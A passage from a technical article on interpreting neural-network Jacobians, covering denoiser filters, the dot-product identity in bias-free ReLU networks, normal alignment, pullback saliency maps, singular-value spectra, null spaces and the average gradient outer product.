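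Each row of the Jacobian was a filter adapted to its surroundings. It averaged over the smooth region around its pixel without blurring across edges, and it averaged over a larger area when the noise was stronger. For ten natural images with noise of σ = 50 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, most of the Jacobian's singular values were close to zero. The singular vectors with larger values showed features of the clean image, and the rest looked like noise. The left and right singular vectors nearly matched, so the Jacobian was approximately symmetric, and the network in effect projected the noisy image onto a small set of patterns adapted to that image.

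Mohan and colleagues measured the size of this set by the sum of the squared singular values, a different formula from Balduzzi's effective rank. This sum fell roughly in proportion to 1/σ, so stronger noise left fewer patterns, but the clean image still lay almost entirely within them. Mohan and colleagues warn that this description holds only very close to the image.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues looked more closely at these patterns in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023), using a denoiser trained on 100,000 photographs of faces. The leading eigenvectors of the Jacobian were waves that followed the contours of the face or filled its smooth regions, with finer waves at smaller eigenvalues. Two denoisers trained on separate sets of 100,000 faces learned nearly the same function, so the patterns do not depend on the particular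 training images. Networks trained on 100 images or fewer memorised them.

Yun and colleagues built a sparse coding model in which one can trace where such eigenvectors come from. They added a term ½aᵀMa to the penalty on the weights, where the matrix M describes which patterns tend to occur together, and trained the model to remove noise. The formula they derive for its Jacobian reduces to

J(x) = Φ_A W_A⁻¹ Φ_Aᵀ, with W = ΦᵀΦ + σ²γM

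The subscript A keeps only the patterns active in the current image, and γ is a learned factor that depends on the noise level. Without M, this is the projection onto the active patterns; M also spreads a change in one active pattern to others.

After training on natural scenes, M linked edge patterns that lay along a common line. In an image of separate line segments hidden among random ones, the leading eigenvectors joined the segments into a continuous contour. In faces, they changed distant parts, such as both eyes, together. Without the units that had almost no connection to the pixels, about 30% of the total, the eigenvectors still followed contours but lost this long-range coordination. The model denoised about as well as a conventional network of the same size, which makes it plausible, but does not prove, that larger denoisers work in a similar way.

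### Why removing noise produces this structure

The ideal denoiser, the one with the smallest average squared error, returns the mean of all clean images that could have produced x, weighted by their probability. Its Jacobian is

J(x) = Cov[s | x] / σ²

Here Cov[s | x] is the covariance of the clean pixels given the noisy image. If two clean pixels are still uncertain but likely to be bright or dark together, extra brightness observed at one is evidence for brightness at the other, so the denoiser should raise its estimates of both.

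If two neighbouring pixels have Gaussian values with mean zero, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, their common brightness, along (1, 1), has variance 1.9, and their difference, along (1, −1), has variance 0.1. When noise of variance σ² is added to each pixel, the ideal denoiser multiplies each component by v/(v + σ²), where v is the component's variance. With σ² = 1, it keeps 66% of the common brightness and 9% of the difference. Its Jacobian has 0.37 on the diagonal and 0.28 off it, so each output pixel is a weighted sum of both noisy pixels. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the off-diagonal entries would be zero. If the noise variance rises to 4, the entries become 0.17 and 0.15, so the neighbour counts for almost as much as the pixel itself. Mohan and colleagues also saw their filters widen as the noise increased.

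The training objective also penalises the Jacobian directly. For any well-behaved denoiser f on images with d pixels, the expected squared error equals

E[ ‖x − f(x)‖² + 2σ² tr J(x) − σ²d ]

where tr J(x) is the sum of the Jacobian's eigenvalues. A denoiser that returns its input unchanged has a first term of zero but a trace of d, so its error is σ²d, the full noise. To do better, it must reduce the trace without moving too far from the noisy image. It pays to keep a direction only if the clean image has more energy there than the noise does. The error is small when a few directions hold most of the image, and in natural images these are the smooth regions and contours.

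Trained denoisers only approximate the ideal one, and their architecture affects the result. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained a network on images of disks that varied in position, size and two brightness levels. These images have five degrees of freedom, so for weak noise the ideal Jacobian has only five eigenvalues well above zero. The network's first five eigenvectors closely matched the ideal ones, but it also kept other waves along the disk's edge and in the background, which let noise through. In another test, they shuffled the pixels of every face image in the same way. An ideal denoiser would perform equally well after the shuffle, but the network did substantially worse. Some of the waves in a denoiser's Jacobian therefore come from the network's design rather than the data.

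Similar denoising performance does not guarantee similar Jacobians either. In *On the spectral properties of generative denoiser Jacobians*, Graikos, Jojic and Samaras (2026) compared three models that generate images by denoising repeatedly, all trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The models had almost the same denoising errors, but those that made better images had Jacobians with larger leading eigenvalues. The comparison covered only three models, one much smaller than the others, but the researchers also changed the Jacobian during training. Images improved when they strengthened the response along the leading directions or suppressed the response to random directions, and improved more when they did both.

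### From image structure to class structure

A denoiser is trained to reconstruct every pixel, while a classifier's training loss depends only on its logits, so their derivatives can be very different. To see this in the two-pixel example, we can add two equally common classes with mean pixel values (0.1, −0.1) and (−0.1, 0.1), keeping the variances and correlation within each class as before. The class affects only the difference between the pixels, whose overall variance rises from 0.1 to 0.12. With noise of variance 1, the best linear denoiser still discards 89% of that difference. But the logit difference of an ideal classifier has the gradient (0.18, −0.18), so it depends only on the pixel difference. It doesn't respond to the pixels' shared brightness, which dominates the denoiser's Jacobian.

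The covariance in the ideal denoiser's Jacobian is the sum of the variation among possible clean images within each class and the variation between the class averages. If the noisy image determines the class, the variation between classes is zero. Every leading eigenvector then describes a way the image can vary without changing class, such as a contour bending or eyes shifting. Diffusion models, which generate images by denoising, also have such class-preserving directions.

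The class information lies in a difference between denoisers. The score of a density is the gradient of its logarithm, and for noisy images it equals the ideal denoised image minus x, divided by σ². Subtracting the score for all images from the score for images of class c gives, by Bayes' rule, the gradient of the log probability of that class:

∇ log p(c | x) = (E[s | x, c] − E[s | x]) / σ²

Here E[s | x, c] is the ideal denoised image when the class is known, and E[s | x] is the ideal denoised image when it is unknown. Subtracting one from the other cancels whatever they have in common, and what remains can be very small. *Classification-Denoising Networks* (2024) displays this difference for one example image, multiplied by 500. The leading eigenvectors of the same denoiser's Jacobian show large-scale features of the image. The difference should be small if the noisy image already makes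 the class clear, so the factor of 500 does not measure how much class information images contain in general. The example does show that a Jacobian can be full of recognisable image structure even when the class signal is very faint.

An ordinary classifier need not have this ideal gradient. Noise shifts a denoiser's input in every direction, and any direction it wrongly preserves adds to its error. A classifier trained on clean images is not penalized this way, because its loss depends on the logits at the training images. It can therefore have steep slopes in directions in which those images never vary.

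The tuning argument does support the weaker conclusion that a class gradient consists of edge-like pieces if the first-layer filters detect edges. By the chain rule, the gradient is a weighted sum of the first-layer filters whose units are active, and the later layers determine how much each filter contributes. Later layers with random weights would combine the same pieces, so edge-like texture in a class gradient is not evidence that the network has learned the features of the class.

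## When a class gradient resembles the input

The main mathematical reason to expect a class gradient to look like the input is that, as noted earlier, their dot product equals the class's logit in a ReLU network without biases.

### The dot-product identity

Without biases, each layer of a ReLU network either multiplies by a matrix or sets negative values to zero. Doubling the input then doubles every number inside the network, flips no gate and doubles every logit. In general, f(kx) = k f(x) for any k > 0. Differentiating both sides with respect to k and setting k = 1 gives

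f(x) = ∇f(x)·x

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, use this scaling argument and extend it to networks with biases. They treat the biases b as extra inputs, since doubling x and b together also doubles every logit. The identity becomes

f(x) = ∇ₓf(x)·x + ∇_b f(x)·b

At C = (2, 0) in the hand-computed network, the class 1 gradient (2, −1) has a dot product of 4 with the input. Both hidden biases are −1, and the derivatives of the class 1 logit with respect to them are 3 and −1, so the second term is −3 + 1 = −2. The two terms add up to 2, which is the logit at C. In a numerical check, *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) found that the version with biases held to within about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. The check works only with dropout turned off, because dropout disables units at random and would give the logit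 and the gradient different gates.

The bias term can be large. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using averages collected during training, adds further constants, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these are often much larger than the ordinary biases. In *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations*, Grabska-Barwińska (2020) set the biases to zero in more than 20 ImageNet classifiers. Most of those with batch normalisation stopped working, while only one of those without it lost more than one percentage point of accuracy.

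But the biases could be removed with little loss of accuracy. Grabska-Barwińska gradually removed them from two networks while fine-tuning each to match its original outputs. VGG-16, which has no batch normalisation, recovered its full accuracy, and ResNet-50 recovered more than 99% of it. For a picture of a gazelle, the original ResNet-50 gave a logit of 18.3, but gradient times input summed to a very different value. In the version without biases, both were 20.2, as the identity requires. Removing the biases made maps of gradient times input more accurate but barely improved the best saliency maps.

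Balduzzi calls each row of the Jacobian a facet and treats its dot product with the input as a measure of similarity, so he reads the dog facet as a match for a picture of a dog. This reading fails for sigmoid units because their slope approaches 0 as the output approaches 0 or 1. A sigmoid unit whose weighted input is 5 has an output of 0.993, close to its maximum of 1, but a slope of only 0.0066. The dot product of its gradient with the input is 5 × 0.0066, or about 0.03, which would count as almost no match.

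### A large dot product without resemblance

A dot product depends on the lengths of the two vectors as well as the angle between them. If the input is x = (1, 0) and a class's gradient is (1, 100), the logit is 1, but the cosine of the angle is about 0.01, so the vectors are almost at right angles. A second class with the gradient (0.9, 0) has a logit of 0.9 and a cosine of 1. The network predicts the first class, although only the second class's gradient points in the same direction as the input.

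The identity determines only the gradient's component along x, which equals f(x)x/‖x‖². For an image of 3,072 numbers, it leaves the gradient unconstrained in the other 3,071 directions. The component at right angles to x has no effect on the logit at x, so, as Walker and colleagues point out, the loss at x does not penalize it.

That component affects the logit once the input changes. With the gradient (1, 100), lowering the second input by 0.01 brings the logit to zero, whereas with the gradient (1, 0), the first input would have to fall by 1. A gradient that points along the input therefore makes the logit more robust to input changes, which is one reason to ask when training produces such gradients.

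### Normal alignment

Walker and colleagues call a classifier normal-aligned if, at every training input xᵢ, its Jacobian has the form

J(xᵢ) = cᵢxᵢᵀ

where cᵢ is a list of one number per class. These are the classifiers mentioned earlier, whose class gradients are multiples of the training input, and their Jacobians have rank one. Walker and colleagues compare them to a matched filter in radar, which detects a signal by taking its dot product with a stored template.

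Their first theorem gives conditions under which the best classifier is normal-aligned. The loss must be a convex, non-negative and differentiable function of the logits. At each training input, the squared entries of the Jacobian and the offset must sum to at most a constant α. The data must also be sparse, which here means that the available classifiers include normal-aligned ones whose loss on any one training example can change without changing the loss on the others.

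The proof first absorbs the offset by appending a 1 to each input. The loss at xᵢ then depends on the Jacobian only through each row's dot product with xᵢ. Any part of a row perpendicular to xᵢ uses up some of the allowance α without changing the loss, so the lowest loss comes from making every row a multiple of xᵢ. Because of sparsity, this argument can be applied to each example separately.

The result relies heavily on the sparsity condition, which assumes that suitable normal-aligned classifiers are available. The theorem therefore shows that these classifiers are the best choice when they exist, but not that gradient descent finds them.

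The second theorem is about robustness. Let w be the difference between the gradients of the correct class and a rival, and β the difference between their offsets. In the local linear model, the boundary between the two classes lies at a distance of |w·x + β| / ‖w‖. Since w·x is at most ‖w‖‖x‖, this distance is at most ‖x‖ + |β|/‖w‖, and for a correctly classified input it can reach that limit only if w is parallel to x. Walker and colleagues cap |β|/‖w‖ at a constant λ, which rules out a constant classifier that no perturbation could affect. They conclude that the classifier from the first theorem is as robust as possible. (With offsets, this is true for only one value of the cap, because that classifier has |β|/‖w‖ equal to exactly 1/‖x‖. Without offsets, the conclusion holds as stated.)

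But the theorem describes the robustness of the local linear model, not of the network. Without offsets, the maximum distance is ‖x‖, the distance from the image to an all-black one, which is about 28 for a CIFAR-10 image with every pixel value at 0.5. The local linear model would have to match the network over that distance for the theorem to apply to the network, but Paiton and colleagues changed nearly every prediction with perturbations of length 2 or less, even after adversarial training.

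### How closely trained networks align

Walker and colleagues measured alignment in trained networks as the absolute value of the cosine between each training input and the leading right singular vector of the Jacobian at that input. They trained a four-layer network on 2,000 MNIST digits, rotating and shifting the images and adding noise to them. The network aligned less when these alterations were stronger. On CIFAR-10, larger residual networks aligned more than smaller ones trained on the same number of images.

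Both trends fit the theory, because more varied data make it harder to treat each example separately and a larger network makes it easier. However, both experiments used training that favoured alignment or robustness. The MNIST network was trained with a penalty on the size of its Jacobian, and the CIFAR-10 networks were trained adversarially, so neither experiment shows how far ordinary training aligns a classifier.

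Walker, Humayun and colleagues made a more direct comparison in an earlier paper, *GrokAlign* (2025). They trained a bias-free convolutional network on 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, once with weight decay, which shrinks the weights, and once with a penalty on the squared entries of the Jacobian. They tracked the sum of the Jacobian's rows, which they call the centroid of the linear region. A network is centroid-aligned if this sum is a multiple of the input. With weight decay alone, centroid alignment stayed low and robustness declined as training continued. With the penalty, both improved, and pictures of the centroids looked more like the training images.

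The penalty works because it is equivalent to penalising the network's response to very small random perturbations. These perturbations reveal the components at right angles to x, which do not affect the loss at x. According to the theory, alignment should be easier with a data set of only 1,024 images, so its absence under weight decay is evidence against the idea that ordinary image classifiers align without help. However, the comparison covers only one architecture.

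Centroid alignment is a weaker property than normal alignment, and the individual rows cannot always be inferred from their sum. For cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, the rows at the first theorem's optimum add up to zero, so the centroid vanishes even though every row is a multiple of the image. In a bias-free network, the dot product of the centroid with the input is the sum of the logits. Walker and colleagues prove that certain changes in this dot product during training reveal feature learning, the regime in which a network changes what its units respond to. These changes in the sum of the logits do not by themselves show that the gradient looks more like the input.

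### Class structure or a stored template

The optimal rows for particular losses show how little a normal-aligned Jacobian contains about the classes. With squared error, the correct class's row is a positive multiple of the training image, and all the other rows are zero. With cross-entropy and C classes, the rows are

γ√(C − 1) x for the correct class
−γx / √(C − 1) for every other class

where γ is a positive number that depends on x. With ten classes, these are 3γx and −γx/3. At a training picture of a dog, the cat row is therefore either blank or a negative of the dog at one ninth of the strength, and so is the row for trucks. Nothing in the cat row describes a cat.

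Walker and colleagues also construct a normal-aligned network. It has one hidden unit per training image, with the image as its weights and a threshold high enough that no other training image activates it. If the images have length one and the closest pair has a dot product of 0.9, that pair's units have thresholds of 0.95. Each unit outputs only 0.05 for its own image, so it needs an output weight of 20 to produce a logit of 1. As the data become denser, the thresholds approach 1 and the output weights must grow, which weight decay discourages.

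This network is a lookup table. Its gradients at the training images match those images perfectly because it stores each image individually. A new image that reaches none of the thresholds gets a logit of zero for every class. Walker and colleagues observe that, for a normal-aligned model, no underlying structure connects the training examples.

Networks trained with the Jacobian penalty do generalise to new inputs, however. In one experiment, networks trained on 1,024 MNIST digits from unusually large initial weights took an average of 2,070 epochs (passes through the training data) to meet the criterion for generalising without the penalty, and 329 with it. The penalty also sped up generalisation on tasks without images, such as modular addition. But a smaller Jacobian makes a network smoother in general, so these gains do not show that matching individual images helps it classify new ones.

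A synthetic task from the 2025 paper lets researchers separate alignment from class information. Each input has 40,000 coordinates. The first two are each 1 or −1, and their product is the label. The rest are noise, each 0.05 or −0.05. Walker and colleagues found that centroid alignment rose as a small network learned to generalise, and rose again as it became robust to extra noise.

Although each noise coordinate is small, together they make up 98% of the input's squared length, so a perfectly aligned gradient would have 98% of its squared length in coordinates that carry no information about the label. A gradient that used only the two informative coordinates would have a cosine of at most 0.14 with the input. Rising alignment from a low starting point is consistent with the network learning the informative coordinates, but full alignment would require the gradient to match the noise too.

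Even if a class gradient resembles new images, which the network cannot have stored, that resemblance does not establish that the gradient shows class structure. The function f(x) = ‖x‖ satisfies the dot-product identity, and its gradient, x/‖x‖, is a rescaled copy of any nonzero input, including random noise. Yet the function stores no templates and does not distinguish between classes. Establishing class structure would require evidence that the gradient keeps the features shared by members of the class and leaves out the rest of the image.

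### Effective linear operators and pullbacks

The dot-product identity fails for many smooth networks, but it is possible to restore it with a matrix other than the Jacobian. Many layers multiply their input by factors that themselves depend on the input, such as gates or attention weights. Holding these factors at their current values turns the network, apart from its biases, into one matrix W(x) with

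f(x) = W(x)x

This matrix is the effective linear operator, also called a detached Jacobian in work on language models. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, argue that it generalises the weights of a linear model better than the Jacobian does. They multiply the operator's transpose by a vector with a 1 for the chosen class and zeros elsewhere, and call the result the pullback of that class.

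The pullback differs from the gradient for the activation function SiLU, which returns zσ(z), where σ is the sigmoid function. The pullback treats σ(z) as a fixed gate, while the derivative, σ(z) + zσ(z)(1 − σ(z)), also includes the change in the gate. At z = −2, the gate is 0.12 and the derivative is −0.09. Multiplying the gate by z gives the correct output, −0.24. But a small increase in z lowers the output, which matches the sign of the derivative and not that of the gate. In a network that uses SiLU, the pullback therefore accounts for the current output but can mispredict the effect of even a very small change in the input.

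The effective linear operator also depends on which quantities one holds fixed. For example, the product x₁x₂ equals (x₂, 0)·x if x₂ is held fixed and (0, x₁)·x if x₁ is. The gradient is (x₂, x₁) in either case, but its dot product with the input is 2x₁x₂, twice the output. Attention similarly multiplies weights by values, both computed from the input. Satkiewicz and colleagues hold the attention weights fixed and send the signal back only through the values. They also hold the mean and variance in layer normalisation fixed. These choices are reasonable, but they do not follow from the function the network computes.

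For a ReLU network, including one with max pooling, the pullback and the gradient are the same. To get a different picture, Satkiewicz and colleagues soften the gates in the backward pass and leave the forward pass unchanged. For a ReLU unit with input z, they multiply the backward signal by Φ(z/τ) instead of by 1 or 0, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the temperature τ is 0.6. Max pooling keeps only the largest value in each small window and normally sends the backward signal only to that value. The softened version shares the signal among all the values in the window, with the largest share going to the largest value.

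At A = (2, −2) in the hand-computed network, the hidden units receive 1 and −1, so the softened gates are 0.95 and 0.05. The class 1 gradient changes from (3, 0) to (2.81, −0.05), and the class 2 gradient from (−3, 0) to (−2.76, 0.10). The new x₂ entries have the right signs for a large step, since raising x₂ far enough opens the second gate, which lowers the class 1 logit and raises the class 2 logit. For a small step they should be zero, because x₂ has no effect near A. Softening thus adds information about a neighbouring linear region but makes the gradient less accurate in the current one.

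### The ImageNet comparison

Satkiewicz and colleagues compared gradients with pullbacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using two convolutional networks (ResNet-50 and VGG11) and one attention-based network (PVT). They tested four procedures: a single map, an average over noisy inputs, an average over noisy inputs and weights, and an ascent that moves the image along the map in five steps and takes the total change as the explanation. Across the three networks and five main measures, pullbacks did better in 46 of 60 comparisons and worse in 7, with 7 inconclusive. Pullbacks did better in 33 of the 40 comparisons on the convolutional networks, but in only 13 of the 20 on PVT, where they did worse in 5.

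The table gives average scores for the single map and the ascent. Infidelity measures the error in a map's prediction of how the logit changes when random values replace patches of the image. Focus measures how much of the map falls on the target class in a mosaic of several pictures. Max Sensitivity measures how much the map changes when the image changes slightly. Random Logit, which the 60 comparisons leave out, is the correlation between the maps for the correct class and a random other class. Lower scores are better on every metric except Focus.

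| Network | Map | Infidelity | Focus | Max Sensitivity | Random Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Gradient | 83.3 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-50 | Soft pullback | 6.0 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient ascent | 29.5 | 0.58 | 1.27 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | Pullback ascent | 5.4 | 0.73 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| PVT | Gradient | 8.9 | 0.56 | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| PVT | Soft pullback | 6.3 | 0.62 | 1.07 | 0.01 |
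| PVT | Gradient ascent | 4.5 | 0.55 | 1.24 | 0.01 |
| PVT | Pullback ascent | 1.6 | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

Infidelity and Focus improved in all 12 of their comparisons. The other two main measures, which correlate the size of a map's values with the effect of altering those pixels, gave mixed results. With ResNet-50, for example, both were slightly lower when pullbacks were averaged over noisy inputs than when gradients were.

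### The network or the backward pass

The Infidelity scores are the best evidence that the clearer pictures describe the network. They compare a map's predictions with actual changes in the logit, computed with the unaltered forward pass, so a map cannot score well just by looking clear. For ResNet-50, the softened pullback predicted the effect of replacing patches much better than the gradient did. The gradient is still accurate for small steps, but replacing a patch is a large step, for which a summary of several linear regions can be more useful than an exact description of one.

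It is less clear what the softened pullback summarises. Satkiewicz and colleagues motivate it as an approximation to the pullback averaged over nearby inputs. If the values reaching the units follow independent normal distributions centred on their current levels, Φ(z/τ) is the probability that a gate is open. But neighbouring units in a convolutional network take input from overlapping patches, so their values are unlikely to be independent. SmoothGrad, which averages actual gradients, had an Infidelity of 66.9 on ResNet-50, compared with 6.0 for the softened pullback. SmoothGrad may have used too few samples or noise that was too narrow, but the gap is a reason to doubt that softening simply computes a local average.

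Softening also breaks the identity that motivated pullbacks, because the half-open gates in the backward pass no longer match the gates that produced the logit. The method also omits the biases. Satkiewicz and colleagues argue that biases mainly affect which gates are open and do not contribute directions of their own. This reasonably supports using the pullback as a direction, but the pullback still does not fully account for the logit. In the ResNet-50 that Grabska-Barwińska examined, gradient times input was far from the logit even with exact gates.

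Ten steps of ascent with softened gates towards the class "ostrich" produced features like an ostrich's neck, eyes and beak in photographs that contained no ostriches. Gradient ascent with the same settings mostly produced noise. The rule for softening gates contains no information about ostriches, so those shapes must come from the trained weights and whatever structure in the photograph they build on. This is evidence that the network has learned class features that the raw gradient does not make visible.

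This result is weaker evidence that these features drive the classifier's decisions. The gradient is the direction in which a very small step raises the logit fastest, so a more ostrich-like direction raises it more slowly at first. The ascent also moves far from the original image. Its steps have length 20, so five of them in the same direction would change each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour image by about 0.26 on average, in the units the network receives. The result shows which features the procedure adds along that path, not the derivative at the original image.

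Random Logit most directly tests whether the maps are specific to a class, and pullback ascent did worse on it than gradient ascent for all three networks. Satkiewicz and colleagues plausibly suggest that the ascent reuses visual features that classes share, but structure taken from the input image would raise the correlation in the same way. Even so, at a correlation of 0.21, the maps for two classes are mostly different. The single map had a low average correlation of 0.06 on ResNet-50, but the standard deviation was 0.42, so for many images the maps for two classes were strongly similar or nearly opposite.

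The maps also depend on the temperatures, which are not properties of the network. Satkiewicz and colleagues found no single setting that was best on every measure. Lowering the max-pooling temperature on the convolutional networks improved Infidelity but worsened Focus and stability. Raising the ReLU temperature made the maps more stable but lowered both correlation measures.

One way to separate the effect of the trained weights from that of the backward rule is to recompute the maps with random weights. Srinivas and Fleuret noted in 2019 that some saliency methods are insensitive to this change and some partly reconstruct the input. None of the six measures in the ImageNet comparison tests for this.

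## Singular vectors, null spaces and averages of Jacobians

Class gradients and pullbacks describe one class at a time. The whole Jacobian also shows which input directions affect the outputs most and which have no effect. Averaging it over many inputs shows which directions the network is generally sensitive to. The directions with the strongest effect are not necessarily the ones that separate the classes.

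### The limit set by the number of classes

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, and it cannot exceed the number of rows or columns. A logit Jacobian has one row per class, so for a CIFAR-10 network its rank is at most 10. The input has 3,072 dimensions, so there is a subspace of at least 3,062 dimensions in which changes to the input have no first-order effect on any logit. For 1,000 classes and 150,528 inputs, the rank is at most 0.7% of the number of inputs. The limit is one lower for the Jacobian of the class probabilities, because the probabilities always sum to 1 and so their gradients sum to zero.

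This limit comes from the shape of the matrix and applies equally to an untrained network, so a low rank alone is not evidence that a network has learned low-dimensional structure in the data. That evidence has to come from how uneven the nonzero singular values are, or from a layer with many more units than there are classes.

*Neural Expansion* reports 10 to 15 appreciable singular values for the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network. The number of classes does not limit the count at this layer. In the paper's fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the layer has 1,024 units, so its Jacobian could have up to 1,024 nonzero singular values. The paper gives no threshold for an appreciable value and does not identify which of its CIFAR-10 networks the figure describes. The appendix it cites analyses a network trained on MNIST, where all 512 possible singular values were nonzero and the spectrum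 flattened only around the 300th to 400th. The figure of 10 to 15 is best read as a rough count of the largest values.

### Estimating and summarising the spectrum

Many image networks are encoders, which return a long list of features (an embedding) instead of class scores. A randomised method estimates several of the largest singular values of an encoder's Jacobian at once. It starts with a few random, perpendicular input directions and alternates forward and backward products. Each round multiplies the component along a singular vector by the square of its singular value. At C in the hand-computed network, where the singular values are 3 and 1, five rounds magnify the stronger component by 9⁵, or about 59,000, relative to the weaker one. The method makes the directions perpendicular again after each round so that they don't all converge on the singular vector with the largest singular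 value. It then computes the singular values from a small matrix that describes how the Jacobian acts on the final directions.

Chung and Kim (2026), in *Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations*, applied this method to 26 pretrained encoders, using 32 directions, five rounds and 100 images. It took 5 to 10 minutes per encoder on one GPU. They summarised the singular values by an effective rank, (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ², which is Balduzzi's formula with the singular values in place of their squares. Another common formula for effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of the shares pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼσⱼ.

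The effective rank depends heavily on the formula used. In *A Differential Manifold Perspective and Universality Analysis of Continuous Attractors* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one sample has nine singular values, which round to 30.0, 8.6, 7.5, 5.3, 4.1, 3.1, 3.0, 2.7 and 1.8. The table shows the effective rank of this spectrum under each formula.

| Version | Formula | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|
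| Balduzzi | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 1.5 |
| Chung and Kim | (Σσᵢ)² / Σσᵢ² | 4.0 |
| Entropy | exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ) | 5.8 |

All three formulas give 9 when nine singular values are equal, and 1 when only one is nonzero. They disagree here because the largest value is 3.5 times the next, and squaring the values makes it dominate even more. Effective ranks from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

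Tian and colleagues measured how uneven the singular values were by dividing their variance by the square of their mean. If there are n singular values and this ratio is r, Chung and Kim's effective rank is n/(1 + r). The ratio, averaged over 50 samples per class, ranged from 0.66 to 3.15 across five combinations of network and dataset. With ten singular values, one per class, this corresponds to effective ranks from about 6.0 down to 2.4, so the classifiers responded much more strongly to some of the ten directions than to others.

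Tian and colleagues take such spectra as support for the manifold hypothesis and speculate that training draws samples towards low-dimensional surfaces, but their second experiment suggests a more modest reading. They trained a ResNet-18 on nine kinds of fruit and computed its singular values for those fruits, for watermelons (which were not in its training data), for unrelated ImageNet photographs and for random pixels. The spectrum was uneven for every kind of photograph and much less so for random pixels. The network evidently responds differently to photographs and noise, but the unrelated photographs belonged to none of the nine classes, so an uneven spectrum is not a sign that the network has recognised a class.

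### Feature changes that leave the logits unchanged

The null space of a Jacobian J(x) contains the directions v for which J(x)v = 0. Tian and colleagues prove that if the Jacobian of a smooth map with m input dimensions has rank k at x and never exceeds rank k elsewhere, then the inputs around x with the same output as x form a surface of dimension m − k. For a smooth CIFAR-10 classifier whose logit Jacobian has rank 10 at x, this surface has 3,062 dimensions. The null space is the surface's tangent space at x, but the surface can curve, so a long straight step along the null space may still change the logits.

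*Make it SING* (Yadid, Levi et al., 2026) avoids this problem by analysing only the last layer, which is linear. This layer computes the logits by multiplying the last hidden features h by a matrix W and adding biases. If Wn = 0, adding any multiple of n to h leaves every logit unchanged. By the chain rule, the full Jacobian is W times the Jacobian of h. An input change therefore has no first-order effect on the logits if it does not change h, or if it changes h only by a vector in the null space of W. SING examines the second case.

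Suppose a network's last layer has the weight matrix W and maps three features to two logits, y₁ = h₁ + h₂ and y₂ = h₃. The null space of W is spanned by (1, −1, 0), because raising h₁ and lowering h₂ by the same amount leaves both logits unchanged. For the features (3, 1, 2), the component in the null space is (1, −1, 0), and subtracting it leaves (2, 2, 2). Both sets of features give the logits (4, 2). If h₁ is usually larger than h₂ in pictures of dogs and smaller in pictures of cats, the difference h₁ − h₂ carries information about the class, but the logits don't depend on it.

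For a real classifier, the method proceeds as follows:

1. Factor W by singular value decomposition to find its null space.
2. Subtract the null-space component from the features of an image.
3. Translate the original and altered features into the image space of CLIP, using a linear map fitted on ordinary images.
4. Measure the angle between the two translated vectors, and how much the angle to a caption such as "an image of a jellyfish" has changed.

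The last step works because CLIP's training placed images close to their captions. The first angle measures how much the meaning of the features has changed overall, and the second measures how much their class meaning has changed. In one example from Yadid and colleagues, changes of less than about 10 degrees in the first angle and 3 degrees in the second were barely visible.

An image generator can turn both feature vectors into pictures, but these are only illustrations. The classifier's logits are exactly equal for the two feature vectors, though not necessarily for the generated pictures.

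Yadid and colleagues compared five ImageNet classifiers using 10,000 feature vectors from each. In DinoViT, a vision transformer pretrained without labels with the DINO method, removing the null-space component typically changed the angle to the correct class's caption by less than 1 degree. In ResNet50, the changes were larger and varied more between classes, with porcupines and sports cars among the most affected. Yadid and colleagues describe this as class meaning leaking into the null space.

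They also moved the features of sports car pictures along the direction within the null space that most increased similarity to the jellyfish caption, until the translated features had turned by 40 degrees. The angle to the caption changed by about 12.0 degrees for ResNet50, 5.0 for DinoViT, and between 9.2 and 12.4 for the other three classifiers. The logits stayed the same throughout.

The size of the null space may explain much of this difference. ResNet50 has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so the null space of its last layer has at least 1,048 dimensions. The transformer has 1,024 features, so its null space may have only 24. With so few directions, the null space can hold less class meaning and allows less freedom to steer towards jellyfish. DinoViT also had the highest ratio of overall change to class-related change. This ratio partly corrects for the smaller total effect, but not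 for the difference in the number of directions. A fairer comparison would use classifiers with the same number of features.

The measurements also depend on the linear map to CLIP, which fits well but not exactly. On validation images, the average cosine similarity between translated features and CLIP's own was 0.89. Removing the null-space component may also produce features unlike any the map was fitted on. Even so, the ResNet50 results suggest that a direction can carry class information when the logits are completely insensitive to it, so a zero in the Jacobian shows only that the classifier does not use that direction locally.

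### The average gradient outer product

A spectrum or null space computed at one input may not apply to another. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) combines the gradients from many inputs into one matrix. For a function with a single output, it is

G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

where the sum runs over n inputs. Each term is a square matrix containing every product of two entries of the gradient. For a direction v of length one, vᵀGv is the average squared slope of f along v. With several outputs, one adds up the matrices for all of them, which gives the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x). The eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues are the directions to which the outputs are most sensitive on average.

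At points A, B and C of the hand-computed network, the class 1 gradients are (3, 0), (−1, −1) and (2, −1). Their outer products have first rows (9, 0), (1, 1) and (4, −2), and second rows (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−2, 1). Averaging them gives

G = [ 4.67  −0.33 ; −0.33  0.67 ]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. On average, the squared slope along x₁ is seven times that along x₂, although the two are equal at B.

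Squaring keeps slopes of opposite sign from cancelling. For f(x) = x₁² at inputs with x₁ equal to −1, 0 and 1, the gradients are (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0). Their average is zero, which would suggest that neither input matters, but G has 8/3 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The AGOP therefore identifies the relevant axis in cases like the three clusters of Baehrens and colleagues, where the gradient at the central point is zero. The price is that G does not show whether moving along the axis raises or lowers the output. (Anthropic's work on language models averages the Jacobians themselves, which keeps the signs but allows cancellation.)

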